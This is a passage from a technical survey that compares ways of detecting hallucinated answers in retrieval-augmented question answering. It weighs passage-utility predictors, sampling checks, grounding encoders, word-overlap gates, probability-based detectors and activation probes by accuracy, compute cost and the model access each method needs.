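Five extra runs gave a better result for two checks but not for semantic entropy. Its original scores were slightly riskier for right answers than for wrong ones, and reversing them only brought it just above chance. Cherif attributes this to small models often repeating the same misconception when they are wrong but phrasing right answers in different ways.

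The run counts are debatable. Zero is too low for the entailment check, because a language model must split each answer into claims before the entailment model can test them. Five may be too high for self-evaluation, because Cherif defines it as the model rating the claims in a single response.

The AUROCs also mix question sets with very different error rates. The models were wrong on 93% of TruthfulQA questions but only 2.5% of those from ARC-Challenge, so a check can score well just by rating TruthfulQA answers as riskier. On Natural Questions alone, agreement between samples scored 0.64, self-evaluation 0.56 and the entailment model 0.41, which is worse than chance.

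Cherif also proposes a way to save money by choosing a check for each question. A small classifier estimates how risky the question is, then sends 40% of questions to the entailment model, 25% to the agreement check and 35% to self-evaluation. This takes an average of three extra runs instead of five, with an estimated AUROC of about 0.634. But that estimate is simply the weighted average of the three checks' scores:

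0.40 × 0.584 + 0.25 × 0.638 + 0.35 × 0.688 = 0.634

Sending the same shares of questions to the three checks at random would give the same estimate, so the estimate is not evidence that the classifier chooses well. Scores from different checks may also not be comparable, which could lower the combined AUROC. Cherif calls the estimate an upper bound. The idea could still work with passage utility as a low-compute first check and sampling for doubtful cases, but only a direct test would show how much accuracy it preserves.

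*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that extra generations often add little. Its score needs only the probabilities from a single answer. At each token, the researchers measure how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. They take the average and the highest of these values, compare both with a reference collection of earlier answers, and combine the two results.

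Across ten models and eight question sets, this score had an average rank of 6.29 among 17 methods, compared with 6.16 for the best method. The difference was not statistically significant, and several of the leading methods need five or more generations. Ordinary perplexity was often just as good as this score. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.72 for this score and 0.70 for semantic entropy.

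Villani and colleagues calculated these figures on the same answers they used to build the reference collection, which could inflate their results. The effect is probably small, because the version that ranked so well used no right-or-wrong labels. A more serious limit is that the score performs worse on answers of fewer than ten tokens, and most answers in the passage-utility tests are that short.

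### What falling prices change

AI is getting cheaper so quickly that any dollar figure soon goes out of date. Roodman and Bye estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Roodman's full analysis, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), puts the decline at about 47% per quarter since 2023, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

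How fast costs fall depends on what one measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that token prices for a given level of performance may fall 10- to 1,000-fold a year. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.23-fold on a harder set.

Cheaper computing lowers the cost of every check by the same factor. If all prices fall 13-fold, semantic entropy with shared prompts still costs about 20 times as much as passage utility, and a developer must still check the same number of questions to recover the cost of training. A smaller QA model would change the relative costs. If a three-billion-parameter model could answer as well as Gemma2-9B, sampling would take a third as many operations, while the encoder would take as many as before.

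As model prices fall, passage utility saves less money even if the cost ratios between the checks stay the same. A developer who saves $1,000 a month by using it instead of sampling would save about $77 a month if prices fell 13-fold over a year. Writing training questions and maintaining the predictor are unlikely to get cheaper that quickly, so the financial case for training a predictor weakens over time for a system that keeps the same level of performance. But many developers will move to stronger models or let them reason for longer. Their cost per answer may then hardly fall, and ten extra samples will remain expensive.

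## How does it compare with encoders that read the answer and with cheaper signals?

Sampling and self-evaluation need extra runs of the QA model. A grounding checker uses a separate encoder instead, as passage utility does, but it also reads the finished answer. It can therefore catch mistakes the QA model makes even when the passage is good.

### How a grounding checker works

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, describe an encoder that marks the unsupported words in an answer. It is a version of ModernBERT, a successor to BERT that can process longer texts, with either 150 or 396 million parameters. It checks an answer in four steps:

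1. The software joins the passages, the question and the answer into one text of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. The encoder processes this text in one pass and produces a vector for each token.
3. An output layer turns the vector of each answer token into a probability that the passages don't support that token.
4. Neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 form a span, which a developer can highlight for the reader.

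Kovács and Recski trained the encoder on RAGTruth, a set of about 18,000 answers from several language models, with the unsupported spans marked by hand. The models had answered search questions, summarised news stories or written about a business from its data. On the search questions, the larger encoder flagged 75% of the answers that had an unsupported span, and 66% of its flags were correct. When prompted to judge the same answers, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 91% of those with an unsupported span, but only 33% of its flags were correct. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of check to code and the output of software tools.

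Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* describes a checker that gives the whole answer one score, from 0 for unsupported to 1 for fully supported. Vectara, which sells retrieval systems, counts a score of 0.5 or less as a hallucination. The score depends on which text is the source. In Vectara's example for an early version, the source states that Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny, and the claim that Manny was a fan of Wahlberg scores close to 0.

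Another of Vectara's examples is a passage about the film *Boyhood* that doesn't name its director. A summary of the passage adds that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. The early version of HHEM scored this summary 0.98, and version 2.1 scored it 0.26. The lower score is correct because the passage doesn't support what the summary adds, even though Linklater did direct *Boyhood*.

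These encoders add little to the computation an answer requires. *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)* reports that the open version of HHEM has about 110 million parameters, which is as small as the utility predictor. The larger LettuceDetect needs about 0.6 trillion operations for a text of 750 tokens, four times as many as passage utility but only 5% of what Gemma2-9B needs to process a prompt with five passages.

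### A misread passage and a false one

One RAGTruth question asks for an explanation of quartiles. A retrieved passage correctly states that the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. The model wrote that the third quartile splits off the "highest 75%", and the annotators marked those words as conflicting with the passage.

A utility predictor would probably score this passage highly, because it explains what the question asks about. A grounding checker reads both the passage and the answer, so it can find the conflict between them. The predictor could give a warning only if it had learned that the QA model often misreads such passages, and even then it would also flag the correct answers.

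The checker fails when the QA model repeats a false claim from a passage. Setiawan's altered passage lists Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn as the singer of "I'm gonna run away from you". If the model answers "Anne Archer", the passage fully supports the answer, so even a perfect grounding checker will pass it. Bouke acknowledges the same limit for a check based on the answer's dependence on the passages.

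The utility predictor might catch such errors, because its training labels record whether each answer was right. It would probably miss the Anne Archer passage too. But it gave a low score to the passages behind the wrong answer "Target Corporation". A grounding checker might well accept that answer, since one of the passages reports that the NAACP gave the retailer failing grades.

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata didn't include a grounding checker in their main comparison, and neither Kovács and Recski nor Bouke tested a utility predictor. The two methods can't be ranked by their published scores, which are based on different labels. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata count an answer as an error if it doesn't match the reference, while in RAGTruth an error is an answer that contains an unsupported span. The answers also differ in length. Most in the passage-utility tests are short phrases, and those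 in RAGTruth are often paragraphs. A fair comparison would run both checks on the same answers and label each answer for both kinds of error.

### Counting shared words

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAGScope*, tested how well a check can do without any language model. Their simplest score is the share of the answer's words that don't occur in the passages, leaving out common words such as "the":

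uncovered share = 1 − (answer words that occur in the passages / all answer words)

Their full version, which they call a gate, combines this share with about a dozen similar measures, such as the longest run of words that appears in both the answer and the passages, and the fraction of the answer's numbers that the passages contain. A logistic regression learns a weight for each measure and produces one risk score.

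The researchers tested the gate on 2,700 RAGTruth answers, 35% of which contained unsupported content. They scored each answer with weights learned only from answers to other source texts. The times in the table are for one answer on an ordinary processor (CPU).

| Check | AUROC | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered share | 0.779 | 0.7 |
| ROUGE-L (longest sequence of shared words, allowing gaps) | 0.792 | 3.6 |
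| Full gate | 0.798 | 6.2 |
| Small DeBERTa entailment encoder | 0.560 | 146 |
| HHEM | 0.655 | 223 |

The gate was more accurate than both encoders and at least 23 times as fast. However, the researchers ran the encoders in ways that probably made them less accurate. DeBERTa received only the three source sentences that shared the most words with the answer, so it could miss the sentence that supported or contradicted a claim. HHEM received the source text only up to a 512-token limit. Kovács and Recski found that the median RAGTruth example has 741 tokens, so the limit probably removed relevant text in many cases, which can make a supported claim look unsupported.

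The gate also learned its weights from RAGTruth labels, while the encoders had no such training. This training explains at most part of the difference, because the uncovered share reached 0.779 without any. Liu and colleagues note that longer inputs or checking each claim separately might improve the encoders' results, and they do not conclude that word counts are better than encoders in general.

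Pooling the three tasks also makes the gate look better than it is within any one of them. Unsupported content occurs in 64% of the texts about businesses, but in only 23% of the news summaries and 18% of the answers to search questions. Ranking the answers by task alone would give an AUROC of about 0.73, higher than either encoder's. The gate can partly distinguish the tasks by clues such as answer length. Measured separately on each task, its AUROC is 0.77 for search questions, 0.68 for summaries and 0.66 for texts about businesses. The published results for the encoders cover only the pooled answers.

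Word counts can't detect an error that reuses the passage's words. The model's mistake about quartiles is an example, because "highest" and "75%" both occur in the passage.

The gate's learned weights also transfer badly to new sources. Liu and colleagues tested a simpler version, without ROUGE-L and three other measures, on 14,900 examples from six sources, including medical questions and financial reports. The AUROC was 0.879 when the training data included examples from all six, but averaged 0.466, slightly worse than chance, when they trained the gate on five sources and tested it on the sixth. On RAGTruth it was 0.218, so the gate usually rated supported answers as riskier than unsupported ones.

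The uncovered share, a plain word count with no weights to learn, averaged 0.644 on the same six sources. Training only on labelled answers from the new source gave 0.665 with 50 answers and 0.685 with 200. A developer without labelled answers is better off using the uncovered share. The utility predictor also does worse on unfamiliar questions, but it stayed above chance on every set tested.

### Taking the passages away

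Bouke's check measures how much each sentence of an answer depends on the passages. A language model, which need not be the one that wrote the answer, calculates the probability of the sentence twice, once with the passages in the prompt and once without them. For a sentence of n tokens:

gap = (1/n) Σ [log P(token | earlier tokens, passages) − log P(token | earlier tokens)]

The prompt includes the question both with and without the passages. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.8 with the passages and 0.1 without them. The gap is log 8, or 2.08, which suggests that the sentence draws on the passages. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the gap is 0.22, and the check flags the sentence as suspicious.

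Bouke compared this check with trained checkers on the same sentences. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unsupported sentences in RAGTruth, in meeting summaries, and in answers to short factual questions, most of them medical. The last column gives the estimated computation per sentence for RAGTruth.

| Check | RAGTruth | Meetings | Short questions | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, model with 1.5 billion parameters | 0.717 | – | – | 0.43 trillion |
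| Gap, model with 14 billion parameters | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 | – |
| DeBERTa entailment encoder, large version | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 | – |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 | 0.72 trillion |
| Language model judge, 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 | 20.4 trillion |

The gap needs labelled examples only to choose a threshold, and with the small model it uses about 1/47 as much computation as the judge. But MiniCheck is far more accurate on RAGTruth and uses less than twice as much computation as the gap. Adding the gap and related measures to MiniCheck's score or the judge's did not improve either. The gap is mainly useful when no trained checker suits the subject.

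Bouke gave the DeBERTa encoder five parts of the source text, one at a time, and kept the best match. The encoder reached 0.721 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.560 in Liu and colleagues' test. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Bouke used a larger version of the encoder and scored sentences instead of whole answers, but they suggest that an encoder's result depends heavily on the text it receives.

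The gap works worst on short factual questions, the kind passage utility was designed for. If the scoring model has already learned that Linda Davis sang with Reba McEntire, "Linda Davis" will be probable even without the passage, so the gap will be small and the check may flag an answer that is both right and supported.

An extra step can show a reviewer where a sentence came from. The software removes one part of the source text at a time and finds the part whose removal lowers the sentence's probability most. Three annotators judged 120 supported sentences and found that this part fully or partly supported the sentence in 82.5% of cases.

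### Signals from inside the QA model

Perplexity reduces all of an answer's token probabilities to one number. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps the probabilities in order, so a detector can learn from where in the answer the model became uncertain. For each token, HALT records the probabilities of the chosen token and the 19 most likely alternatives. It adds five derived measures, such as how evenly the probability is spread over the alternatives. A small recurrent network then processes the sequence in both directions and estimates the risk that the answer is wrong. The network has about five million parameters, a thirtieth as many as the smaller LettuceDetect.

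The order of the probabilities carries much of the information. On a mixture of ten kinds of task, HALT reached an F1 score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect, while the best detector that used only summary statistics of the same probabilities reached 0.43.

On RAGTruth, HALT's AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.83 for LettuceDetect and 0.63 for perplexity. LettuceDetect was trained only on RAGTruth, while HALT was trained on a mixture that included it. HALT did much better than LettuceDetect on mathematics and other reasoning problems, but those problems have no retrieved passages for LettuceDetect to check answers against.

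In these tests, the researchers ran answers from various models through Llama-3.1-8B to obtain the probabilities. In a separate test on Llama's own answers, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD but only 0.65 on HotpotQA. Each QA model also needs its own detector. When the researchers applied the detector trained on Llama's probabilities to Qwen2.5-7B's probabilities, its F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Training a new detector takes 10 to 25 minutes on one A100, but the researchers used about 60,000 labelled answers.

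Another approach uses the QA model's activations, the vectors that its layers calculate while it processes a text. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, take the vector at the last token of the question, h_Q, and the one at the last token of the answer, h_A. They then remove from h_A the part that points in the same direction as h_Q:

v = h_A − (h_A · h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q

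If h_Q is (1, 0) and h_A is (3, 2), then v is (0, 2). The researchers expected the part they removed to depend mostly on the question's subject, leaving a more general sign of error. They calculate v at several layers and train a small classifier on the results.

They trained this classifier on three general question sets and tested it on biomedical questions, where its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.78, depending on the QA model. SAPLMA, an earlier probe that uses only the answer's activations, reached 0.55 to 0.64. Removing the question's direction explains only part of that gap, because their own classifier reached 0.66 and 0.72 with the two Qwen3 models when trained on h_A alone, compared with 0.77 and 0.78 when trained on v. When the training and test questions came from the same set, a version that also used h_Q scored 0.78 to 0.92. In all 16 combinations of model and question set, it matched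 or beat a method that compares ten sampled answers.

The probe adds 0.0126 seconds to a generation that takes about 0.64 seconds, an increase of 2%. Yao and colleagues measured this with Qwen3-14B on an A100, processing 256 questions at a time, so the times for a single question could differ. They don't mention including retrieved passages in their prompts. A misleading passage might change the activations, just as it changes token probabilities, and their results don't show whether the probe would still work.

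### What each check needs access to

Many developers send their prompts to a model that another company runs. They receive the answer but can't inspect the model, which rules out some of these checks.

| Check | Needed for each answer | Possible with a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Passage utility | Question and passages | Yes |
| Grounding checker or word count | Passages and answer | Yes |
| Context sensitivity | Question, passages and answer | Yes, using an open model to score the answer |
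| HALT | Probabilities of 20 tokens at every step | Only if the provider returns them |
| Activation probe | Vectors from the model's layers | No |

Shapiro and colleagues write that most providers return such probabilities, but developers have to confirm this for their model. Otherwise, they can run the finished answer through an open model, as the researchers did on RAGTruth. The probabilities then measure how likely the answer is under the open model, not under the model that wrote it.

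Activation probes have no such workaround yet. Yao and colleagues suggest transferring what a probe learns on an open model to a closed one, but leave this for later work. The probe for Gemma-2-9B in *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) needs even more access, because it also requires a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's activations into 131,072 features.

### Checking in two stages

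A developer can reduce the cost of an accurate check by using it only on answers that a cheaper one finds suspicious. If the cheap check costs c₁ per answer, the accurate one costs c₂, and a fraction f of answers goes on to the accurate one, the average cost is:

average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Out of 1,000 answers like those in Liu and colleagues' test, 349 would have unsupported content. Suppose the gate, which takes 6 milliseconds per answer, accepts the 500 answers with the lowest risk and sends the rest to a language model judge. Suppose also that the judge takes 2,000 milliseconds per answer, catches 90% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. The average time per answer is then 6 + 0.5 × 2,000, or 1,006 milliseconds.

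In the researchers' test, 14.1% of the answers in the low-risk half had unsupported content. The gate would therefore accept about 70 of the 349 unsupported answers without sending them to the judge. The judge would catch 251 of the other 279.

| | Judge checks every answer | Gate first, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 2,000 ms | 1,006 ms |
| Unsupported answers caught | 314 | 251 |
| Unsupported answers missed | 35 | 98 |
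| Supported answers wrongly flagged | 65 | 22 |

Halving the time nearly triples the number of missed errors, but it also prevents two thirds of the false alarms. The gate passes 80% of the errors to the judge, which catches 90% of those, so together they catch 72%. Even a perfect judge would raise this only to 80%, because the gate has already accepted the other 70 errors. The gate is still useful, since sending a random half of the answers to the judge would catch only 157 errors.

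These losses depend on the task. If the gate accepts the safer half of the answers to search questions, 6.7% of the accepted answers have unsupported content. For texts about businesses, the figure is 53.6%, so accepting half would make little sense. Liu and colleagues recommend setting a threshold for each task and regularly checking a sample of the accepted answers. Without these checks, the developer cannot notice the errors that the gate misses.

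Using two stages takes less computation than using the second alone only if c₁ is less than (1 − f) × c₂. By Bouke's estimates, computing the small model's gap takes 0.43 trillion operations per sentence and MiniCheck takes 0.72 trillion. If half of the sentences go on to MiniCheck, the average is 0.79 trillion, which is more than running MiniCheck on every sentence. With the 14-billion-parameter judge as the second stage, the average would be 10.6 trillion, compared with 20.4 trillion for running the judge on every sentence.

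Passage utility could be the first stage, since its score is available before the answer. But if a system sends only answers with low utility scores to a grounding checker, it will miss errors that only the checker can catch. For example, the misread passage about quartiles will probably score highly, so the system won't send that answer to the checker.

A developer can run both encoders on every answer, since passage utility and the larger LettuceDetect together take about 0.75 trillion operations, or 6% of what Gemma2-9B needs to process the prompt. Flagging an answer when either score is bad would catch some errors from misread passages and some from misleading ones. It would also combine the false alarms of both checks, including LettuceDetect's flags on correct answers that the QA model recalled from training.
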